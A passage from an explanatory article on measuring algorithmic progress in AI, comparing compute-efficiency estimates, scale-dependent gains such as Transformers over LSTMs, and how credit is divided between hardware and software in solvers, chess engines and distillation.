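The left side is the score $y$ converted to log-odds, which have no upper limit. $C$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ depends only on the release period and captures methods that spread through the whole field, $\nu_j$ captures the developer's own methods, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is particular to one model. Dividing a term by $\beta_c$ turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. For the last of the three periods, relative to the first,

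$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

so shared progress was worth 7.5 times as much compute.

That factor covers the whole window, roughly early 2023 to late 2024, and converting it to a yearly rate would be misleading. The term for the middle period was 0.702, slightly higher than the term for the last period. In the fit, all of the shared gain therefore came between the first and middle periods, although the terms are uncertain enough that some later progress is possible.

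Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models, which were mostly small, were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of minor developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same company also varied widely. After accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. These gaps make a model's date a poor guide to the quality of its software, which supports Whitfill's premise. They don't show whether the bias makes the estimate by Ho and colleagues too high or too low.

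Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that better methods matter most for making small models good. By the end of the period they studied, the smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest score needed 50 times less compute than at the start. They estimate that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. This figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so they used an outside estimate of about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOPs. More than a year later, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, which used an eighth of that amount. The general pattern held when they dropped outside estimates like this one. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

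### Reasoning models and a best guess for 2026

Reasoning models are a big omission from most of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training compute to match its successor o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. This is the gain from one change of method, on tests that suit it, so it isn't a yearly rate. It also leaves out the extra inference compute that o1 uses on each question.

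There is no good estimate of yearly algorithmic progress in post-training in general, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year but has not explained the figure.

In a February 2026 essay, Ho weighed the published estimates and gave a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training, including post-training. It is a personal judgement, and Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that it might change from one day to the next. Ho believes progress is fast mainly because quite different methods all give severalfold savings a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b also used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, which implies a twofold to fivefold saving a year.

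If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not radically different. Ho's explanation is that much of the saving came from better data, and that some methods save more compute as training runs get bigger.

### Which question each number answers

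The estimates differ in what they hold fixed, which compute they count, and whether they allow followers to learn from leaders' models. Figures are savings per year unless the table gives another period.

| Estimate | Result | Compute counted | What it compares | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× (44× in seven years) | Training | Fixed capability: AlexNet's accuracy | None, all trained from scratch |
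| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | Pre-training | Fixed loss, all models to 2023 | Not separated |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50) | Training, mostly pre-training | Software quality at the frontier | Left out where known |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Training, mostly pre-training | Fixed capability, cheapest model to reach it | Included |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× (about 1.4–8) | Inference | Fixed score, cheapest open models | Included |
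| Mertens and colleagues, shared part | 7.5× over the whole window | Training | Fixed score, average across developers | Included |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | About 10×, once | Pre-training | One new method against an older one | Not considered |
| Ho's 2026 guess, for Epoch AI | 10× (2–50) | All training | Fixed capability, by judgement | Not specified |

Different questions require different measures of algorithmic progress, and averaging the rates would not help answer any of them. Predicting when a small group could train today's best model requires an estimate of the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability. That estimate should include distillation, because the group would use it if it could. An estimate of how far a leading laboratory could get on its present chips should exclude distillation, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A company planning to run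 millions of agents needs to know how fast inference costs are falling.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for how quickly the compute required for a given capability falls. At 3-fold a year, the compute needed to train a dangerous capability would take 6.3 years to fall by a factor of 1,000. It would take 2.5 years at 16-fold and 1.7 years at 60-fold. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers measured. The paper is concerned with the spread of existing capabilities, so the catch-up figures are the relevant ones, though the evidence for them is weaker than for the slower rates.

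Agreement between estimates can mislead as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three sources with nearly the same halving time: 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 7½ months implied by Gundlach and colleagues, and 6 months implied by a guess of fourfold progress a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the 8 months refer to training compute up to 2023, and the 7½ months to the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. Either figure could be badly wrong without affecting the other, so the match confirms neither. The research teams also overlap. Ho co-wrote three of the estimates in the table and made the guess for 2026, and Neil Thompson of MIT also co-wrote three.

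*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates tenfold annual growth, but in effective compute, whereas Ho's tenfold figure is for software alone. The paper multiplies a 1.5-fold annual improvement in hardware per dollar, a 2.5-fold increase in spending and a threefold gain from software to get 11.25, which it rounds down to ten. Combining Ho's figure with the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year.

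Some forecasts depend more on the rate of efficiency progress than on anything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without additional chips or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model's compute is the inference compute that runs the automated researchers, but several of the efficiency estimates it draws on are for training. A better measurement of how fast the compute needed to run a model falls would therefore be more useful for this purpose than another estimate of training compute.

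## Why the measured gain depends on scale and on the method compared

Whether a new method saves the same share of compute in large training runs as in small ones depends on how steeply loss falls with compute under each method. Suppose the loss above the floor is $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one. By definition, the new method with compute $C/f$ matches the old one with compute $C$:

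$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b}$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the two methods plot as parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them shows the gain. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. The lines cross somewhere, and at lower compute than that the old method is better.

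If $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.06$, then $1 - a/b$ is one sixth. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, roughly its rate since 2010, the gain grows by a factor of $4.1^{1/6}$, or 27% a year. This growth requires no new inventions, because developers switch methods once and then build bigger models.

In this formula $C$ is the old method's compute, but developers who have switched run the new method. If their compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, the old method's compute would have to grow $4.1^{0.06/0.05}$-fold, or 5.4-fold, to match the new one. Measured against the new method's compute, the gain therefore grows by a factor of 5.4/4.1, or 33% a year. A statement such as "a 50-fold gain at $10^{19}$ FLOPs" is incomplete unless it specifies which method used the $10^{19}$ FLOPs.

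Most yearly estimates, including the sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that better software raises capability equally at every level of compute. The researchers acknowledged that software might instead change how quickly capability rises with compute, and left that case for future work.

### Small models with one part changed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and retrain the model. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

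| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting weights | 1.67 |

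All the changes in the table except the last are differences between a 2017 Transformer and a modern one. Multiplying their individual gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but making all the changes together gave 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For that comparison, multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

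Their explanation is that the parts of each design suit one another, so an old part does more damage in a modern network than it did in its original one. But some of the shortfall arises because they took the combined gains from lines fitted to many runs. If the gains are read off individual training curves instead, the gain from the post-2017 changes is 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM is 5.9.

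Either way, the total is far below 22,000. It reaches only about 76 even after including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens).

### Two changes whose value grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then varied model size, training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the loss above it fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

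To get within 3.4 of the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by

$$10^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx 2.4$$

Research on speech models provides independent support. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol found an exponent of 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, and the LSTMs were better at small sizes. The same calculation gives a weaker effect for speech, a factor of about 1.5 for each tenfold increase.

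The other change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size in proportion to $C^{0.73}$, which left little of any increase in compute for more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, which led to Chinchilla, implies $C^{0.45}$. Gundlach and colleagues ran no new experiments on this. They assumed Hoffmann's curve was correct, then calculated the loss that Kaplan's recipe would produce and the compute that Hoffmann's recipe would need to match it. Their formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1 at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, 3.7 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ and about 7 at $10^{23}$. The mistake made very little difference at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues worked, which may be why it took two years to be found.

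For the compute of 2023, which they put at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, the reconstruction is:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain, with shares measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 between that and 22,000 unexplained. At $10^{16}$ FLOPs the total gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would bring in a decade if its performance doubled every two years. Someone training small models would therefore have seen hardware improve faster than algorithms.

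### Exponential progress or none

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but never changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. The gain over an ordinary Transformer without experts would stay at a factor of 2. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows that the developer is not improving the method.

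The flat line depends on the assumption that mixture of experts saves the same share of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain instead grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the other a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$. If either is right, efficiency measured against even the ordinary Transformer would rise with scale without new inventions.

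The Transformer's measured gain also depends on which LSTM it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain version that researchers could have built in 2012. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a modern redesign of the LSTM consistently reached a lower loss than a Transformer at the same compute. The Transformer's gain over that version would be less than 1.

People disagree about how far this undermines the published yearly rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 purely because models get bigger. He argues that the method of Ho and colleagues would record this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement, about 39% a year, although the algorithm never changed. A commenter doubted this because the dataset includes many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates.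 If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the commenter reasoned, the fit should show no progress in that period.

The commenter is right in principle. A fit to Transformers alone could attribute the whole improvement to compute. But Ho and colleagues fitted one set of exponents to data from before and after the switch to Transformers, and compute rose over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of the date. The effect the commenter describes could account for much of their estimate, but not necessarily all of it.

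### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The largest runs in these experiments used roughly $10^{17}$ FLOPs, but the conclusions are about models trained with 100,000 times as much. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the amount of scale dependence might change with scale. Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOPs by the $6ND$ formula, and the fitted line comes within 2.5 of the floor only at several times that compute.

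A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, twice the later figure. The 88% share is more robust, since the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation they tried.

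The division into scale-dependent and constant changes also depends on treating the difference between the exponents of the modern and 2017-style Transformers, 0.093 and 0.089, as negligible. Extrapolating that difference to 2023, as was done for the LSTM, would roughly double the gain from the post-2017 changes.

Uneven tuning is another source of error, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings at each size might give the LSTM a steeper scaling line. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than their single-layer one, but they acknowledge that a thorough search could shrink the difference or change the scaling relationship.

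The biggest omission is data. Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets, and they left data out of the 3,360 because the published estimates were too uncertain. Patel and Han filled part of this gap in September 2026 with *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on datasets from the same years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to 12.0 times more compute, and better recipes to 3.7 times more. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, the compute gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they multiplied the gains from ablations.

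It is uncertain whether the gain from data grows or shrinks with scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. In that case, $f(C)$ would fall as $C$ rises, so small experiments would overstate the gain at larger scales.

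The measurements also leave out post-training. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, but nobody has measured that gain as a function of compute. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only when compute grows can't explain this improvement, and Ho considers better data a more likely cause.

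### Evidence from speed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, keeps model size and data nearly constant. Entrants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100s. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records with the change behind each one. Over the first ten records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 7.8, and no single step sped up training more than 1.5-fold. For example, adding a new optimizer called Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and updating a software library cut it from 13.1 to 12.0.

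*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated the operations behind each record. By then the total speedup was about thirtyfold, nearly all of it from doing fewer operations. Running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1, probably because the starting program was already well optimised. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a much larger gain, but one that includes better use of the hardware.

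In both the contest and the ablations, small models improved through many modest steps, at well below the rate of almost threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. For 2019 to 2023, however, Gundlach's paper predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold at this scale, while the contest's average rate implies 6.77-fold. The higher figure depends on the assumption that progress was steady, and results from a contest that began in 2024 can't show whether an improvement dates from 2021. Gundlach also suspects that entrants found tricks that work only on this task, and that the paper missed some innovations.

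The contest offers little evidence for or against scale dependence. Its gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger in the smaller model. But the organisers fix the model size in advance, so entrants have no reason to look for methods that help only in much bigger models.

Byrnes relies on published work and reaches a similar view of the small steps. Leaving aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of changes, and listed 15 others from recent Chinese models. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023 and that several of the 15 fall outside its scope. This answers the objection to the paper, but not to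 Byrnes's guess, which covers the years up to 2026.

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the chips better and 8 from data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is possible. Gundlach would give data quality only a factor of 2 to 4 over this period. Gundlach attributes much of the rest to using data better, since OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by repeating a small dataset many times.

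### Experiments that would test the finding

The most direct test of whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing is to train an LSTM with far more compute. The fitted lines predict that an LSTM trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs would only match a modern Transformer trained with about $1.1\times10^{18}$. If the advantage stopped growing at 29-fold, the LSTM would match a Transformer trained with $3.4\times10^{18}$. The two predictions differ by an easily detectable 0.18 or so in loss. An H100 at 35% utilisation does $10^{20}$ operations in about 80 hours. An LSTM would take longer because it must process tokens in order, and a fair comparison needs many tuning runs, but the experiment would still cost a tiny fraction of what a leading model does.

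Patel and Han propose repeating their grid of recipes and datasets with 100 or 1,000 times the compute, to find out whether data or recipes gain more from scale. Ho would like to see larger ablations and separate estimates for post-training. The post-training experiment is the hardest to design. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, which would all have to stay fixed, and that there is no accepted way to measure how well its benefits carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

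## Whether gains from learned software should be counted apart from hardware

A new AI model usually combines better software with better chips, so anyone who reports progress has to decide how to credit the two. Some analysts count hardware and software gains separately, while others combine them into one figure for effective compute. Sceptics doubt that there is a single correct way to divide the credit.

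### Separate accounts

Supporters of counting software and hardware gains separately argue that a forecaster who adds them together loses information, because the two kinds of gain spread differently. Faster hardware speeds up many programs, while a software gain may help with only one task. Anyone who has the software can also copy it at once for almost nothing, but each extra chip has to be manufactured.

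Optimisation software gives some support for the difference in breadth. Linear programming finds the best values of many quantities under limits, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all the relationships are linear. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the search much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran one old solver on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor. Over 33 linear problems, the modern chip was 21 times as fast on average, with individual speedups ranging from 16 to 47 times.

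Software gains varied far more than hardware gains. On nine mixed-integer problems, switching from an old solver on an old chip to a new solver on a new chip gave speed-ups ranging from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. If hardware accounted for a factor of about 20 on each problem, software contributed a factor of less than 2 on one problem and about 2,200 on another.

However, hardware gains are also coming to help fewer kinds of programs. Koch and colleagues note that a faster clock and more memory bandwidth speed up old programs without changes, but that programmers must at least recompile a program to use new instructions and substantially redesign it to use many cores. As of 2020 they knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, which suit dense matrices, whereas solvers work on matrices that are almost entirely zeros. Apart from neural networks, even fewer programs benefit from low-precision matrix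 units. Nvidia's Rubin is much faster than the H100 in low-precision formats, but its dedicated 64-bit circuits are slower.

Programmers can widen the benefit of new hardware by rewriting their software. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes a new family of solvers designed for GPUs. But a gain that needs both a new chip and a new algorithm doesn't clearly count as either a hardware gain or a software gain. Software for AI can also be very general, since one better language model may translate, write programs and answer science questions better than the last. In AI, software gains can therefore be broader than hardware gains.

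The point about copying is stronger. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a small cluster can run it. The paper concludes that governments could hardly verify that every copy of a dangerous model was gone. But each copy needs a chip to run, so copying spreads an ability much faster than it increases the total work AI systems do.

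Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, measures training in "logical compute", the work that a dense version of the model would need if it used the same number format throughout. Lu divides logical compute by the energy used to get an efficiency, then splits this into four factors: silicon, number formats, model architecture, and systems engineering such as scheduling. Because the reference stays fixed, skipping half the arithmetic raises efficiency instead of reducing logical compute. But Lu calls the split heuristic, since the factors interact strongly. Eight-bit training, for instance, requires both a chip with 8-bit units and a training method that tolerates the rounding.

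### A single figure for effective compute

The argument for one figure is that capability depends only on the product of software efficiency ($A$) and training compute ($C$). If so, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, tenfold better software and tenfold more training compute lead to equally capable models. A forecaster of capability then needs only the product, and does not have to decide whether 8-bit training counts as hardware or software progress.

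That holds only if the software saves the same share of compute at every scale, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers apparently did not. Distillation causes a different problem, which Epoch AI describes in a note to Ho's essay. Suppose the largest training run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOPs and distillation reproduces its abilities with a tenth of the compute. By the usual definition this is a tenfold gain, so a developer with $10^{25}$ FLOPs now has an effective compute of $10^{26}$. But without a stronger teacher, the developer cannot match an undistilled run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs.

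Someone defending the single figure can exclude distilled models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did where it could identify them. This corrects the figure for the leading laboratories, but the savings that only followers can use then have to be counted separately.

### No unique split

Programmers write for the machines they have, and chip designers build for the programs they expect, so the benefit of new software may depend on the hardware, and vice versa. If part of a gain appears only when both are new, no measurement can determine how to divide that part between them. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) concede in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that the two kinds of progress "cannot be separated entirely", and Koch and colleagues agree.

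The objection matters only if the part of the gain shared by hardware and software is large. If new hardware gives a 20-fold speed-up whether it runs old or new software, both sides can agree on the hardware's contribution. Researchers can check this by running all four combinations of old and new hardware and software.

### Linear programming and the missing fourth test

The most quoted example comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speed-up. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

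The hardware and software factors multiply to the total, but they would do so however large their shared part was if one factor had been calculated by dividing the total by the other. Ruling out a shared part would also require knowing how fast the 2003 algorithm ran on a 1988 computer.

Researchers often don't test new software on old hardware because doing so is awkward. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells solvers, describes running the first version of the CPLEX solver, from 1988, on a 2.0-gigahertz Pentium 4. Koch and colleagues likewise measured the hardware gain with an old solver and the software gain on a new computer, because modern solvers would not run on the old 32-bit machines. This method counts everything a new solver gains from larger memories and parallel processing as software progress.

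One production model is also a poor guide to the average gain. For 2001 to 2020, Koch and colleagues found a 20-fold gain from hardware, a ninefold gain from algorithms for linear programming and about a 50-fold gain from those for mixed-integer programming. They think these figures understate the algorithms' contribution, because newer solvers can handle 149 problems in one standard collection that no old solver could solve within 24 hours.

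Such failures greatly distort the averages. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX that found a 67.9-fold gain on mixed-integer problems. Grötschel cited a gain of about 30,000-fold for almost the same period. Hernandez and Brown report that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, which gives about 28,000-fold in 16 years and so fits Grötschel's figure. The 67.9-fold figure comes from a test with a limit of 30,000 seconds, within which the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems. When an old solver runs out of time, the extra time it would have needed is not counted, so the measured gain is too small.

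### A complete swap

Fichte and colleagues did run all four combinations, for a problem called SAT. A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable in a set that satisfies a long list of logical conditions. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved by the best solver in each group.

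| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

New hardware alone raised the number of problems solved by 20, to 93, and new software alone raised it by 33, to 106. Using both raised it by 122, which is 69 more than the sum of the separate gains. Ho and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that algorithms mattered as much as hardware, a conclusion that rests on the similarity between 93 and 106. But more than half of the improvement appeared only when the hardware and software were both new.

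This does not prove that the new solvers gained more speed from the new computer than the old ones did. If many problems were just beyond the new solvers' reach on the 1999 machine, the same speed-up would have let them solve many more. Researchers can therefore find a shared part when they count solved problems but not when they compare speeds. Still, the oldest solver, Grasp, gained very little from twenty years of hardware progress, going from 73 solved problems to 76.

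The choice of tests probably made hardware look less important. Fichte and colleagues avoided newer problems that were too large for the old computer, and they left out solvers that use many processors at once.

### Chess at different playing strengths

Chess has a long record of performance measured on a single scale, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) suggested dividing progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers.

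Christiano proposed two experiments to separate software improvement on old hardware from adaptation to bigger machines. In the first, the new engine runs on the old computer with less and less computing time until the old engine can match it. The reduction in time measures how much the software has improved on the hardware its predecessors were built for. In the second, the old engine gets more and more time on the new computer until it can match the new engine. The increase in time measures both that improvement and the adaptation to bigger machines. If the first experiment gave a factor of 100 and the second 10,000, adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100.

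Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already tried something close to the first experiment. Stockfish 8, an engine without a neural network, matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating when running at the speed of a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. The software advantage was at most two to three orders of magnitude, and it shrank on the slowest machines, where no algorithm can do much.

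*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, but good desktop processors had become only eight times as fast over those years. Running Stockfish 3 on the faster processor raised its rating by 189 points. That was 50% of the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the versions mostly play each other.

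The answer changes even more with the playing strength chosen. By one estimate, a modern engine could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the same win well over a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore looks far more important at that strength, but software looks more important at the strength of 2015 engines, because the 1995 program could not practically reach that level on any computer.

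Hardware's share of progress in chess depends on the playing strength at which it is measured, because extra computing adds fewer and fewer rating points. A commenter on Christiano's post put the gain from one doubling at about 300 points for an engine with very little computing, 70 in the usual range and 30 after ten or so doublings. Gaining the last few hundred points with hardware alone would take an enormous increase in computing, and software that supplies those points is credited with the whole increase.

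### Dividing the surplus

Suppose that new hardware makes an old program run 1,000 times as fast, and that new software makes an old computer 50 times as fast. If the gains were independent, together they would give a 50,000-fold speed-up. Suppose the measured speed-up is instead 500,000-fold, perhaps because the new software needs more memory than the old computer had. The extra factor of 10 is then credited to whichever upgrade the analyst counts second.

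| Order | Hardware's factor | Software's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 1,000 | 500 |
| Software first | 10,000 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 3,162 | 158 |

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. One takes every order in which the members could have joined, notes what each added on joining, and averages. Because speed-ups multiply, the average here is over logarithms. For hardware it is

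$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log_{10} 1{,}000 + \log_{10}\frac{500{,}000}{50}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 4) = 3.5$$

and $10^{3.5}$ is about 3,162. The same calculation gives software a factor of about 158. Each has its stand-alone gain multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, so they share the surplus equally, and the two factors multiply to 500,000.

Nobody measured that equal division. It follows from a rule that contributors who are equally necessary to a surplus should receive equal parts of it. The rule is reasonable, but other choices are too:

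- On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley value credits hardware with 61% of the total gain. Putting hardware first gives it 53%, and putting software first gives it 70%.
- Averaging the speed-ups themselves instead of their logarithms splits the credit almost exactly in half.
- If the analyst lists processors and memory as two contributors, and the surplus needs both of them as well as the software, it splits three ways. Software's factor then falls from 158 to 108.

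The computers run equally fast in every case. An analyst can avoid the problem by publishing the measured speeds for all four combinations of old and new hardware and software, as Fichte and colleagues did with their counts of solved problems. Readers who need a single split can then apply their own convention. Under the Shapley value, software would account for 67.5 of the 122 extra SAT problems solved and hardware for 54.5.

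### Weights as stored computation

Learned software makes it even harder to separate software gains from hardware gains, because trained weights store the results of earlier computation. Unlike devising a better search method, training a network adds a large amount of computation to the developer's ideas, and everyone who copies the weights benefits from that computation.

Chess programmers have long stored computation in a simpler form, the endgame table, which lists the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left so that the engine can look it up. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 rating points. Christiano wanted to leave such tables and learned heuristics out of the comparison if producing them took more computing than the old engine's makers had available, because including them could greatly overstate what human research had achieved. Stockfish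 has used a neural network by default since version 12, so the 32-fold gain of version 13 over version 3 includes some stored computation.

Distillation passes stored computation from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the token that actually came next. DistilBERT, an early example, is a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

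Whether that counts as a large efficiency gain depends on who pays for BERT. Let BERT's training cost 100 units:

| What the analyst charges to DistilBERT | Cost | Saving compared with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training run | 3 | 33-fold |
| Its own run and a tenth of BERT's, shared among ten students | 13 | 8-fold |
| Its own run and all of BERT's | 103 | None |

Counting only the compute for the final training run is right for a company that can use an existing teacher model for free, but a company that would have to train a teacher and had no other use for it should also count all of the teacher's training compute. If every developer who trained a student from the same teacher did so, an industry total would count the teacher's compute many times.

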